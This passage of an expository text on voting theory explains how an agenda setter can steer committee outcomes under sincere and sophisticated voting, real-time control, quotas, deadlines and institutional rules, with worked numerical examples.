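All these bounds assume Euclidean preferences, though Feld and colleagues strongly suspect that the general pattern holds without this assumption. Some non-Euclidean preferences become Euclidean when an axis is rescaled. For example, if every voter cares twice as much about schools as about roads, doubling the length of the schools axis makes their preferences Euclidean, and the bounds hold in the new units.

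The bounds can fail if voters weigh the issues differently from one another. Suppose five members have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With Euclidean preferences, the four outer members form two opposite pairs, so (0, 0) is unbeatable, r is zero, and no sequence of votes can move the outcome farther from (0, 0).

Now suppose the member at (1, 1) dislikes missing her target for schools by 1 million as much as missing her target for roads by 2 million. The proposal (0.3, −0.6) now beats (0, 0), with her vote and those of the members at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The yolk calculated from the ideal points still has a radius of zero, because nobody's ideal point has changed, but one vote has moved the outcome 0.67 million from the yolk's centre. Every other point can be beaten too, so no outcome is stable. A yolk calculated from ideal points alone can therefore greatly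 overstate how well protected a group is.

*How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) mentions a vigorous debate over whether voters judge options by distance or in some other way, such as directional voting. In pure directional voting, people prefer options on their own side of a neutral point, and prefer them more strongly the farther out they are. If a majority leans even slightly in one direction, it will approve every further step that way. The setter can then move the outcome outward by the full permitted step in every vote, so her progress no longer slows as she gets farther from the centre.

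## Voters who look ahead and an agenda fixed in advance

The long paths in the budget example work because each member compares only the two options being voted on. If the setter must publish every proposal and the order of votes before voting starts, members can look ahead. Sophisticated voters work out which final outcome each vote will lead to and vote for the outcome they prefer. This reduces the setter's power under the amendment procedure but can increase it under the successive procedure.

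### Working back from the last vote

Robin Farquharson analysed this kind of voting in a 1969 book that draws heavily on a letter Pliny the Younger wrote in A.D. 105 about the order of votes in the Roman Senate. Richard McKelvey and Richard Niemi described it as a multistage game in 1978. Voters solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last vote. Everyone votes sincerely in that vote because nothing follows it, so anyone who knows the majority relation can predict the result of each possible final pairing. In the vote before that, each option therefore leads to a known final outcome, and voters choose between those outcomes. Repeating this step back to the first vote gives a single result if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent.

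Barberà and Gerber (2017) explain in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* why a standard of rationality weaker than backward induction would not be enough. If everyone votes the same way, no single voter can change the result, so even a unanimous vote for an option that everyone dislikes can be an equilibrium. Backward induction excludes such cases because each voter always backs the final outcome she prefers.

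In the four-option example, voter 1 ranks the options z, w, x, y; voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w; and voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The default is z, and the setter likes w best, then x, y and z. Her agenda for sincere voters was y, then x, then w. In the last vote, w would beat x but lose to y, so voters who look ahead know that choosing between y and x in the second round means choosing between y and w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they keep y, even though x is voter 2's favourite. The setter ends up with y, her third choice.

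A different fixed agenda gets her x. Ali and colleagues have her propose x first and y second. In the second round y would beat z but lose to x. The first vote looks like a choice between z and x, but it is really a choice between y and x:

| Voter | Prefers, between z and x | Prefers, between y and x | First vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | x | for x |
| 2 | x | x | for x |
| 3 | z | y | against x |

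Voter 1 decides the outcome. She likes z best, but voting for it would leave her with y, her worst option. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to x and have enough votes to keep it. To win voter 1's support for z, though, voter 3 would have to promise to vote against y, her own favourite, in the second round, and voter 1 has no reason to believe such a promise. The group adopts x and then rejects y, which was on the agenda only to make rejecting x unattractive.

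Looking ahead would also have changed the result in the school aid case. The amended bill would fail and the plain bill would pass, so the vote on Powell's amendment was in effect a choice between no bill and the plain bill. Northern Democrats preferred the plain bill to no bill and could have saved it by voting against the amendment. But they would then have had to explain to their constituents why they had voted to let segregated schools receive federal money. A representative who must answer for each vote separately may be unable to vote in a sophisticated way even when she knows how.

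### Options that the default covers

When z is the default, the setter cannot get w with any fixed agenda under the amendment procedure, because z covers w. That is, z beats w and also beats x, the only option that w beats.

Nicholas Miller introduced covering to voting theory in 1980, along with the uncovered set, which contains every option that no other option covers. In the example, the uncovered set is x, y and z. Miller's *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) collects several slightly different definitions. The differences matter only when options can tie, which his 1980 article ruled out by assuming an odd number of voters with strict preferences.

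Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that with sophisticated voters and a fixed amendment agenda, the setter can reach only options that the default does not cover. Their proof uses a shortcut for finding an agenda's outcome. The shortcut builds a list, starting with the last option and working back to the first. Each earlier option joins the list only if it beats everything already on it, and the final option to join is the outcome. For the agenda z, x, y, the list starts with y, x joins because it beats y, and z stays off because it loses to y, so the outcome is x.

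The shortcut gives the same outcome as backward induction. Suppose c is in force and the list is built from the proposals still to come. We claim that c survives if it beats every option on the list, and that otherwise t, the last option added, wins. This is clear when one proposal is left. The inductive step puts another proposal, p, before the others.

- If p does not beat the whole list, adopting it leads to t. Keeping c leads to c if c beats the list and to t otherwise, so p changes nothing.
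- If p does beat the whole list, adopting it leads to p. Since p beats t, only a c that beats both p and the list can stop it.

The proof starts from the fact that the outcome beats everything else on the list, because it joined last. If the default is on the list, the outcome is either the default or an option that beats it. If the default is not on the list, some option on the list beats it, and the outcome either is that option or beats it. So the outcome is the default, beats it, or beats an option that beats it. The default cannot cover such an outcome, because it would have to beat both the outcome and everything the outcome beats.

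The setter can also reach every option that the default does not cover, using at most two proposals. If her target beats the default, she proposes only the target. Otherwise, she makes the same two proposals that work on sincere voters, but puts the target first.

To move the budget committee from (1, −0.57) to (1, 1.6), for example, the agenda setter now proposes (1, 1.6) first and (2.5, 0.5) second. Voter 1 would rather keep the default, but she votes for (1, 1.6) because rejecting it would leave her with (2.5, 0.5), which is farther from her ideal.

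The theorem also rules out any outcome that every voter likes less than another option on the agenda, including the default. If everyone prefers z to w, then any majority that prefers w to some other option also prefers z to that option, so z covers w. The setter can therefore no longer lead the budget committee to a budget that leaves every member worse off than the default would. The 1981 version of Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* concludes that the way a group constructs its agenda constrains what majorities can choose.

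### How far two steps can go

In the spatial model, one majority step can move the outcome at most 2r farther from the centre of the yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. Two steps can add at most 4r, so if the default is at distance d from the centre, the outcome can be at most d + 4r away. McKelvey (1986) developed this bound. An earlier version, *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change* (McKelvey 1983), shows that the uncovered set is centred on a kind of median for the group, whose size depends on how symmetrically the ideal points are arranged.

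In the budget example, 4r is 2.31 million, but two majority steps from the centre of the triangle can reach points at most 2.0 million away. The setter can get close to that limit by announcing (2.98, 0.58) as her first proposal and (1, −0.57) as her second. Members 2 and 3 vote for the first proposal, although it is almost twice as far from member 3's ideal as the default, because (1, −0.57) would be slightly worse for both of them.

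The limit is usually tighter for larger groups. For 75 voters drawn at random from the 10-by-10 square, 4r averages 1.76, about a quarter of the distance from the center to a corner.

The bound d + 4r is less reassuring if the default is already extreme, since it does not rule out outcomes even farther out. Feld and colleagues report that sophisticated voting under the amendment procedure ends within 4r of the centre of the yolk if that centre is a feasible outcome. By the argument above, it does not matter where the agenda places that option. A rule that lets members add one moderate compromise to the setter's list could therefore protect them from an extreme default.

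The theorem constrains the setter much less when a group divides a fixed sum. Suppose that three members share 100 million, the default gives them 50, 50 and 0, and the setter wants as much as possible for member 3. She announces two proposals, first (2, 0, 98) and then (1, 60, 39). The second would beat the default with the votes of members 2 and 3, but it would lose to (2, 0, 98), which members 1 and 3 prefer. Member 1 will therefore get 2 million if the first proposal passes and 1 million if it fails, so she votes for it and gives up 48 of her 50 million. The default does not cover (2, 0, 98), so the outcome is consistent with the theorem, though most people would not consider the setter's agenda power limited.

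### When every option must come to a vote

So far the setter could leave options out. If every option must come to a vote and she controls only the order, her choice is narrower. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) identifies exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure. These options are now called the Banks set.

One can find a member of the Banks set by starting with any option, adding one that beats it, then one that beats both, and continuing until no remaining option beats everything in the chain. The last option added, at the top of the chain, can win, and every possible winner is at the top of some such chain. The setter makes the top option win by placing the chain at the end of the agenda, ordered from top to bottom. In the four-option example, x beats y and nothing beats both, so x can win. But w beats only x, and z beats both w and x,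 so any chain with w at the top can be extended, and w cannot win.

Every option in the Banks set is uncovered, but some uncovered options are not in the Banks set. Banks gives an example with nine options, of which six are uncovered and only five can win. Reversing the majority result between two of the options that cannot win would let the sixth uncovered option win without changing the uncovered set. He also proves that at least three options can win whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so the order of votes then always matters, even if every voter looks ahead perfectly.

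Banks knew of no simple method for finding the set, and Gerhard Woeginger showed in 2003 that it is hard in general to tell whether a given option belongs to it. The setter's task is much easier if she can leave options out, because she then needs only her target and at most one other proposal.

If the default must come last, the chain has to start with it, so the outcome must beat the default directly. Feld and colleagues point out that the setter can therefore do no better than make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is y in the four-option example.

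### The successive procedure

Voters can be easier to steer when they look ahead under the successive procedure, where accepting an option ends the voting. Suppose the agenda is w, x, y, and the default z takes effect if the group rejects all three. If the group reached the vote on y, it would accept y over z. Voters would therefore treat the vote on x as a choice between x and y, and the group would accept x. This makes the vote on w a choice between w and x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the group accepts w in the first vote, although every voter prefers z to w.

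The setter has taken the majority path from z to y to x to w and listed its options in reverse. Each option on the path beats the one that would win if members rejected it, so the first option on the agenda wins. With a fixed successive agenda that ends with the default, she can therefore reach any option on a majority path from the default. In the spatial model, McKelvey's theorem implies that she can usually reach every option. She could present the budget committee with its four earlier budgets in reverse order. Members 1 and 2 would vote at once for the deep cut to the roads budget, because the next budget on the list is slightly worse for both.

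The table shows the best outcome the setter can get from default z under each arrangement. In the successive procedure, sincere voters accept an option only if they prefer it to every option still to come.

| Procedure | Place of z | Sincere voters | Sophisticated voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | first | w | x |
| Amendment | last | y | y |
| Successive | first | w | y |
| Successive | last | y | w |

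Requiring the default to be voted on last limits the setter under the amendment procedure, whether members vote sincerely or look ahead, but the same rule lets her get the outcome she wants most under the successive procedure if members look ahead.

Barberà and Gerber compare the procedures when the setter may put all the options in any order. Miller proved in 1977 that, with simple majority rule and no ties, the possible outcomes of the successive procedure are the options in the top cycle, which can be reached by a majority path from every other option. The Banks set is always part of the top cycle, so the successive procedure is easier to steer, as it is with sincere voters. Barberà and Gerber show that this ranking holds for every quota, the number of votes an option needs to win. They also show that the amendment procedure never selects an option if every voter prefers the same other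 option on the agenda, whereas the successive procedure can select such an option under any quota short of unanimity.

The size of the gap between the top cycle and the uncovered set depends on the problem. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that must give one house to each member, where members care only about their own house. With five or more members, the top cycle always contains one, two, all but two, all but one, or all of the possible assignments. With five members there are 120 assignments, and for most combinations of rankings only two are uncovered. Majority votes can tie in these problems, so the results for strict majorities carry over only approximately.

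### Raising the quota

Barberà and Gerber find that requiring more than a simple majority does not reliably protect a group from manipulation. Under either procedure, the order of votes is irrelevant only if one option beats all the others and loses to none of them, and simple majority rule produces such an option for the widest range of preferences. When the order does matter, no quota always leaves the setter with the fewest outcomes to choose from.

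In one of their examples, two voters rank three options z, y, x, two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, z, y. If an option needs three of the five votes to defeat a later one, the majorities form a cycle, and the setter can obtain any of the three options under either procedure. If it needs four, only the majority for y over x is large enough, and the setter can obtain y or z but not x. If it needs all five, no option can defeat any other, so the last option on the agenda wins and the setter can again obtain any of the three. Under the amendment procedure, requiring unanimity always gives the setter at least as many possible outcomes as any other quota.

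In these results, the setter chooses which option comes last, and that option wins if nothing else reaches the quota. If the rules reserve last place for the existing default, raising the quota above a simple majority can only shrink the set of outcomes she can reach, because each step away from the default then needs more votes. A voting body should therefore settle the order of the agenda before the size of the majority.

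### What voters must know and believe

Feld and colleagues note that sophisticated voters need to know only which options on the agenda beat which others, not each other's full rankings. But an agenda with ten options has 45 pairs, and a mistake about one of them can change the result. Suppose voter 1 wrongly believes that z would survive a vote against y. She then votes against x to save z, and the group ends up with y, the option she likes least. The setter also loses her second choice as a result.

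Outside observers have difficulty telling whether voters are looking ahead. In *Sophisticated Sincerity*, Austen-Smith (1987) points out that legislators' preferences are usually private. He proves that sophisticated votes look exactly like sincere ones if members use the amendment procedure, know one another's preferences, and vote on an agenda that is itself the result of strategic choices. A record of apparently sincere votes is therefore weak evidence that members did not look ahead.

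Voters must also believe that the setter will follow the agenda she announced. Suppose she announces x first and y second. If x passes, she would gain by proposing w instead of y, because w beats x and she likes w best. If x fails, she would still propose y, which she prefers to z. Voters who expect this see the first vote as a choice between w and y. Voter 2 then votes against x, her own favourite, and the group ends up with y. The setter can get x by announcing this agenda only if something prevents her from changing it after the first vote.

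## An agenda setter who chooses each proposal as the votes come in

Committee chairs and party leaders can usually see how one vote went before they choose the next proposal. This lets a setter adapt, but it also means she cannot commit to an announced agenda, and voters who look ahead know that. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the paper behind the four-option example, shows that in a wide range of problems the setter still gets her favourite outcome whatever the default, even though every voter looks ahead.

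### Three rounds are enough for w

Under real-time agenda control, the group uses the amendment procedure for a fixed number of rounds, T, and the setter chooses each proposal after seeing how the earlier votes went. The option in force after round T takes effect, and the setter and voters care only about which option that is. Everyone knows T and everyone's preferences. Neither the setter nor the voters can make binding promises, and each voter votes as if her vote decided the result.

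The solution uses the setter's favourite improvement on each default p, written φ(p), which is the option she likes best among p and the options that beat it. In the four-option example, the setter ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst. Only y beats z, so φ(z) = y. Only x beats y, so φ(y) = x. Both w and z beat x, and she prefers w, so φ(x) = w. She ranks w first, so φ(w) = w.

In the last round, she proposes her favourite improvement on the default and it passes. With two rounds left, voters know this, so they treat the vote as a choice between the improvements that would follow. Working backward gives the outcome from each default:

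| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

With three rounds and default z, the setter can propose y, then x, then w, as she would with sincere voters. But the votes now have different meanings:

| Vote | Outcome if it passes | Outcome if it fails | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
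| y against z | w | x | 1, 3 |
| x against y | w | x | 1, 3 |
| w against x | w | x | 1, 3 |

Every vote is in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. In the first round, voter 1 votes for y, her worst option, against z, her best. In the second round, voter 3 votes for x, her worst option, against y, her best. Voter 2 votes against all three proposals, including her own favourite, x. Sincere voters would pass the same proposals, but with a different majority each time.

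All three voters prefer z to w, yet they cannot keep z. If z survived to the last round, the setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. As with the fixed agenda, voter 3 cannot credibly promise to reject y.

The setter can even propose w in the first round. Rejecting it would lead to x, so voters 1 and 3 accept it, and the setter leaves it in place for the remaining rounds.

With only two rounds, the best outcome she can get is x. If she proposed x first, voters would expect her to replace it with w, so she must propose y first and keep x for the last round, when she can no longer replace it. The result is the same as under the fixed agenda of x and then y, but voters don't need to trust her announcement.

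### When the setter always wins

A choice problem is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, the setter and a majority both prefer some other option to it. The four-option example is manipulable because the setter and a majority both prefer w to x, x to y, and y to z. Ali and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite from every default if and only if the problem is manipulable. In a manipulable problem, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

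By induction, T rounds take the group from default d to the option reached by applying φ T times, starting from d. This is clear for one round. Suppose it holds for T − 1 rounds, and let e be the outcome if the first proposal in a T-round process fails. The setter can then obtain only e or an outcome that beats e, and the best of these for her is φ(e). She gets φ(e) by proposing φ(d) in the first round, because applying φ to φ(d) in the remaining T − 1 rounds gives φ(e).

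Each application of φ either replaces the current option with one the setter prefers or leaves it unchanged. After enough rounds, the outcome is an option that she cannot improve on with a majority's support. If the problem is manipulable, her favourite is the only such option. If there is another, a process that starts there stays there.

Manipulability depends on the setter's ranking as well as the voters'. Suppose the list of options is finite and a coin flip decides the majority in each pair. The setter's second-best option would lose to her favourite half the time, her third-best would lose to at least one of the two above it three-quarters of the time, and so on. The problem would be manipulable, giving the setter complete control, in 33% of cases with four options and in about 29% with very many.

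Ali and colleagues obtain a similar result for a continuous range of options, except that the setter may only get arbitrarily close to her favourite. For any distance from her favourite, however small, there is a minimum gain she can make in each round until she is within that distance, so a finite number of rounds is enough. They prove this both for fine grids of options and directly for continuous ones. The direct proof requires each voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes to vote the same way whenever that pair comes up.

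### How a setter gets stuck

Ali and colleagues also change some of the majorities in their example so that the setter cannot improve on x. One way to do this is to change only voter 3's ranking, to x, w, y, z. Now x beats every other option, w beats y, y beats z, and z beats w.

If the default is z in the last round, the setter proposes x, which she prefers to y. Voters therefore know that rejecting every earlier proposal leads to x. She could get w by first moving the group to y, because w beats y. But voters 2 and 3 prefer x to w, so they would reject y in any earlier round. The outcome is x however many rounds there are.

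She would do better with a fixed agenda here. If she could commit to proposing w first and y second, rejecting w would lead to y, so voters 1 and 3 would accept w. Without that commitment, voters know that she would propose x second, so they would not expect rejecting w to lead to y.

The setter can therefore do worse with real-time control than with a fixed agenda when the problem is not manipulable. If she could commit in advance to a proposal for every possible default, she could reach any option on a majority path from the initial default. In a manipulable problem with enough rounds, she would gain nothing from that commitment.

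### Why a third issue matters

On a single issue, the setter cannot improve on any option between her ideal point and the median. Suppose the five members have ideal budgets of 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 million, the default is 70 million, and the setter wants 5 million. She can get a budget just above 10 million in one round, and further rounds do not help her.

Two issues are usually enough for McKelvey's theorem, but not for a setter who chooses proposals in real time. Ali and colleagues show that a two-issue problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. In the three-member budget example, sincere voters would let a setter who wants to cut schools by 1 million and roads by 2.89 million get almost exactly that in four votes. If the voters look ahead and she chooses proposals in real time, applying the φ rule gives about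 (1, −0.58) with one round and (0.08, −0.39) with two. She can go no further because voter 3 wants to move in exactly the opposite direction, and no change would please her and both of the other voters.

When voters were sincere, the setter's four-vote route passed through budgets she liked less than the default. Voters who look ahead block such detours because they know which improvement she would choose in the last round.

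If preferences are Euclidean and there are three or more issues, almost every arrangement of ideal points makes the problem manipulable. With three issues, it is enough that no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane. Ali and colleagues take any policy x other than the setter's ideal point and find an improvement in two steps.

The first step uses the plane through x perpendicular to the line from x to the setter's ideal point. If x is at distance D from that ideal point, a small move of length e within the plane increases the distance by only about e²/(2D). Each voter's mark is the point in the plane closest to her ideal point. Any line through x in this plane contains at most two marks, since three would put those voters' ideal points and the setter's in a single plane.

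With n voters, the line through x and one chosen voter's mark has at least (n − 1)/2 of the other marks on one side. A small move from x toward that side, tilted slightly toward the chosen voter's mark, benefits the chosen voter and everyone whose mark is on that side, who together are a majority.

Second, the setter tilts the move slightly out of the plane, toward her ideal point. Her gain from the tilt is proportional to e and her loss from the sideways move is proportional to e², so she gains overall if e is small enough. If the tilt is also small enough, every member of the majority still gains. The setter and a majority therefore both prefer the new policy to x.

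This gives a setter a reason to bundle issues. Suppose all three budget members also want 1 million more for parks, while the setter wants no increase and the default provides none. She can still use the parks budget to escape the point where she was stuck. If she offers half a million for parks along with slightly deeper cuts, the budget moves from (0.08, −0.39, 0) to (0.03, −0.51, 0.5), which she and all three members prefer. With enough rounds, she can bring the final budget as close as she likes to the cuts she wants, with almost no increase for parks.

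The theorem holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's ideal point is far away, whereas in a fixed amendment agenda, agreement among voters keeps the outcome close to the default. But the theorem guarantees control only with enough rounds. Each application of φ is one majority step, so k rounds can move the outcome at most 2kr farther from the centre of the yolk. As voters' ideal points come together, r shrinks toward zero and the number of rounds the setter needs grows without limit. Complete control over a group that largely agrees may therefore require more votes than the group would ever hold.

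### Side payments, quotas and vetoes

The setter needs far fewer rounds when a proposal can move money or other benefits from one person to another. Ali and colleagues define a distribution problem by two conditions, scarcity and transferability. Scarcity means that whenever someone, including the setter, gets less than her maximum, either another person gets more than her minimum or a different policy would make everyone better off. Transferability means that whenever anyone gets more than her minimum, some policy takes from her and makes everyone else better off.

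Every distribution problem is manipulable. If the setter does not yet have her best outcome, she can either propose something better for everyone or take from one voter and share the proceeds with all the others. Adding side payments to any policy decision makes it a distribution problem.

Suppose the default gives three members 50, 30 and 20 million, and the setter nothing. With one round left, she can take the largest share, leaving the members with 0, 30 and 20. With two rounds left, she can leave them with 0, 0 and 20, and with three she can take everything. With three rounds, members 1 and 2 can expect nothing whether the first proposal passes or fails, so they are indifferent and may vote for it.

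The argument depends on how voters break such ties. If indifferent members support the setter in the last two rounds but oppose her in all earlier ones, member 3 keeps 20 million however many rounds there are. Ali and colleagues call this behaviour capricious, because the same voters resolve the same choice between final outcomes differently in different rounds. Their results for distribution problems exclude it. A tiny bribe would not help the setter either, since members know that she could take it back in a later round.

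If a proposal needs q of n votes to pass, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough for the setter to get her favourite outcome from any default. In each round she can take everything from n − q voters, so this is the number of rounds she needs to cover all n. With nine voters, three rounds are enough for a quota of five or six, five rounds for a quota of seven, and nine rounds for a quota of eight. For any number of voters, three rounds are enough if the quota is at most two-thirds.

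A higher quota thus delays the setter in a distribution problem, but it doesn't stop her unless it reaches unanimity. If no voter has a veto, n rounds are always enough, even under rules that give some voters more power than others. If a voter has a veto, every change needs her approval, so she cannot end up with an outcome she likes less than the default. In the original four-option example, giving voter 1 a veto would keep the group at z, her favourite.

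Being able to make side payments can help the setter even if she pays no one in the final outcome. Ali and colleagues consider a group that chooses public projects and decides who benefits and who pays. The setter gets every project, including those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay for all of them.

### The procedure matters less

With a fixed agenda, the amendment and successive procedures can give the setter very different outcomes. Ali and colleagues find that the two procedures give her the same outcome when she chooses proposals in real time. T rounds lead to the option found by applying φ T times, whether an accepted proposal ends the process or becomes the next default.

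In the four-option example, the group still accepts w in the first vote under the successive procedure with z as the fallback, as it did with the fixed agenda w, x, y. The setter no longer has to commit to that agenda, because she would choose x and then y anyway if the earlier proposals failed.

The equivalence requires that, at each point, the setter can propose every option with a provision that ends the process, or every option without one. It can fail if the rules attach the provision to only some options. If the group could adopt w, y and z only as final decisions and x only as a provisional one, the setter could get no better than y when starting from z.

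Putting the default to a final vote also offers less protection if the setter can introduce another bill afterward. Each bill has to beat the policy in force at its final vote, but once it passes, it becomes the policy that the next bill has to beat. A series of bills therefore works like a series of rounds.

### Deadlines and open-ended processes

The setter's power in these results depends on there being a last round. In that round she can propose x and leave it there, even though she would replace it with w if she had another chance. The deadline commits her to stopping at x, which she could not do on her own.

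Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied a single setter without a deadline. In the version by Anesi and Seidmann, as Ali and colleagues describe it, the process ends only when the setter proposes the current default or the voters reject a proposal. Voters and the setter base their choices only on the option in force. In the original four-option example, the outcomes are:

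- From w, the setter keeps w.
- From x, she proposes w, and voters 1 and 3 accept it.
- From y, the outcome is y. Voters know that x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w, so they reject both.
- From z, she proposes y, which passes and stays in force.

One option dominates another if both the setter and a majority prefer it. The options that can last, w and y, form a stable set because neither dominates the other and every option outside the set is dominated by one inside it, with w dominating x and y dominating z. In general, the setter gets the option she likes best among those in the stable set that either are the default or beat the default.

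If the default is y, the setter gets x in a single round but is left with y when there is no deadline. Ali and colleagues prove that, when there is a finite number of options and nobody is indifferent between any two, adding rounds before a deadline never hurts the setter, but having no deadline never leaves her better off than a single round would. She therefore has an incentive to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or tying her proposal to a measure with its own time limit, such as an increase in the debt ceiling.

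Which model fits better depends on the decision. A budget for a given year has to be settled before the year begins, and each vote takes time, so the number of rounds is finite. A permanent policy that members can revisit at any time looks more open-ended. Ali and colleagues argue that even such a policy can be treated as a separate decision for each future date, as with the US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. These were due to expire in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before that date.

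In a distribution problem under majority rule, the setter keeps the advantage of a known deadline even if everyone learns of it only when three rounds remain. A group that wants the protection of an open-ended process would therefore have to keep the end date uncertain until the last moment, or allow members to reopen the decision afterward.

### When voters know something the setter does not

All these results assume that the setter knows what each voter will accept. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studies a setter who does not. She makes proposals on a single issue until the voters accept one, and wants the largest possible change. The voters want a smaller change, whose size depends on whether conditions are "high" or "low". Only the voters have private information about these conditions. Everyone prefers an early agreement to a late one.

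The setter can learn from rejections, but voters know this and may reject a proposal to get a better one. Ronald Coase described a similar problem for a monopolist selling a durable good. If buyers expect the price to fall, they wait, and the seller can no longer charge a high price.

This problem is less severe when voters have ideal points. Suppose first that there is one voter. In low conditions, her ideal change is 2, and she will accept anything up to 4 rather than keep the status quo of 0. In high conditions, her ideal is 5, and she will accept up to 10. If she rejects the first proposal in high conditions, the setter will eventually offer 4. She likes 4 and 6 equally, since both are 1 away from her ideal, so if delay does almost no harm, she will accept a proposal of about 6 immediately. The setter gets about 6 in high conditions and 4 in low ones.

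If the setter could make only one proposal, she would choose between 4, which always passes, and 10, which passes only in high conditions. Being able to revise helps her if the probability of high conditions is below one half and hurts her if it is above. If the voter would accept up to 6 in low conditions, revising would never help the setter. The voter would prefer 6 to anything larger, so the setter would get 6 in both high and low conditions.

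A committee can be easier to exploit than a single voter. Evdokimov shows that if a proposal needs at least two votes to pass and all voters have equally precise information, there is an equilibrium in which the setter does as well as if she knew the conditions herself. This holds in the limit as the voters' information becomes perfect and the loss from delay goes to zero. Voters can collectively accept a proposal that some of them would rather the group rejected. The model has many equilibria, and this result describes the best one for the setter.

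Raising the quota can also help the setter. Suppose one voter has much better information than the others and would accept up to 10 in high conditions. If the lowest fallback offer is 4, the setter can get 6 from that voter. If a higher quota requires the approval of a more reluctant voter, the fallback might drop to 3. The informed voter then has less reason to wait and will accept up to 7. The setter gains 1 in high conditions and loses 1 in low ones.

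These findings suggest that voters' private information is an unreliable defence against agenda control. They do not carry over directly to the model of Ali and colleagues, which often involves several issues and lets the setter replace a proposal after it passes.

### Mistaken beliefs, voting blocs and other proposers

Ali and colleagues leave open what happens when only some voters look ahead. The original four-option example shows that this can matter a lot. Suppose voter 1 is sincere, but everyone else believes she looks ahead. When the setter proposes y against z in the first of three rounds, voter 1 votes for z, her favourite. Voter 2 also votes against y, to avoid w, so y fails. The setter proposes y again in the second round, and voters 1 and 3 reject it, voter 3 because she expects y to lead to x. In the last round, y passes with the votes of voters 2 and 3. The setter ends up with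 her third choice, although her strategy would have worked if all the voters had been sincere or all had looked ahead.

Another open question is how far voting blocs would reduce the setter's power. If voters 1 and 3 could bind themselves to reject every proposal, they would keep z, which both prefer to w. The setter gets the result it needs in each vote of the model because some member of the potential bloc later has a reason to defect. Parties that can discipline their members might therefore resist a setter better than independent voters can.

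A more direct remedy is to end the setter's monopoly over proposals. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) analyse a procedure that draws a new proposer at random in each round. They assume a single issue, a fixed number of rounds, and a very large number of voters whose ideal points follow a known but not necessarily even distribution. In every round but the last, a proposer does best to propose the median ideal point unless her own is extreme.

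Suppose that ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that voters' losses grow with the square of the distance. A proposer at 0 who proposes 0.5 in the first of two rounds loses 0.25, because nothing can then defeat the median. If she gets the group to adopt 0 instead, the next proposer can replace it with any point, and the first proposer's loss is 0.33 when averaged over the possible next proposers. Even the most extreme proposer therefore prefers the median. For less balanced electorates, two rounds are still enough to reach the median if either the initial default or the first proposer's ideal point is not extreme.

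*Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a procedure that selects the Condorcet winner in one round of voting when the distribution of ideal points is public. Like the random-proposer result, this result relies on a simple setting in which a Condorcet winner exists. Neither result shows what would happen with several issues, where there is usually no Condorcet winner.

Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that a committee that is safe from agenda setters is exposed to another kind of influence. Their committee chooses a policy repeatedly and learns about each policy by trying it. Agenda setters are unable to change its choices if and only if there is a Condorcet winner whatever the members have learned. In that case, an interest group that forces its preferred policy through once can be sure that the committee will choose that policy at least as often over time as it would have otherwise.

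To see why, suppose the committee would have chosen policy B but the interest group gets it to try A instead. Members learn only about A, so B still beats every policy except possibly A, and the next choice must be A or B. If it is B, the committee has tried A and B once each and knows exactly what it would have known if it had tried them in the opposite order. Without a Condorcet winner, trying A first could lead the committee to a third policy and leave the interest group worse off.

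## Rules that limit the agenda setter

Few agenda setters have as much freedom as these theorems assume. A committee chair in a parliament can usually make proposals only on certain subjects, other members can often amend them, and the result may still have to beat the existing policy in a final vote. Rules like these can keep an outcome in place even when a majority would prefer something else.

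### Stability that comes from the rules

In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Shepsle analysed outcomes that are stable because of the rules and named them structure-induced equilibria. Let W(x) be the options that beat x in a majority vote, and let P(x) be the options that someone may propose while x is in force. If members may propose anything, x is stable only when W(x) is empty, which almost never happens with two or more issues. If the rules restrict proposals, x is stable whenever W(x) and P(x) have no option in common.

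Shepsle's model has a committee system that divides the members into smaller groups, a jurisdictional arrangement that gives each group its own subjects, and an amendment control rule that limits how the full assembly may change a committee's proposals. A common amendment control rule requires every amendment to deal with the same subject as the bill. According to Weingast, in *Shepsle and Weingast Corpus, Including Three Unpublished Papers from 1980-1981*, people doubted in the early 1980s whether equilibria that depend on such rules exist, but no longer doubt it.

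Members could try to protect an outcome by trading votes instead of adopting rules. Shepsle and Weingast argued in 1981 that this rarely works, because a deal would have to provide for many possible situations and no court would enforce it. A standing rule covers recurring situations, and members don't have to renegotiate it each time.

### One issue at a time

If each committee has one issue and amendments must stay on that issue, the group in effect votes on one issue at a time. In the budget example, the three members want to add 0, 2 and 1 million for schools, so the median is 1. They want to add 0, 0 and 1.73 million for roads, so the median is 0. Voting on schools and roads separately therefore gives (1, 0), regardless of the default or which issue comes first.

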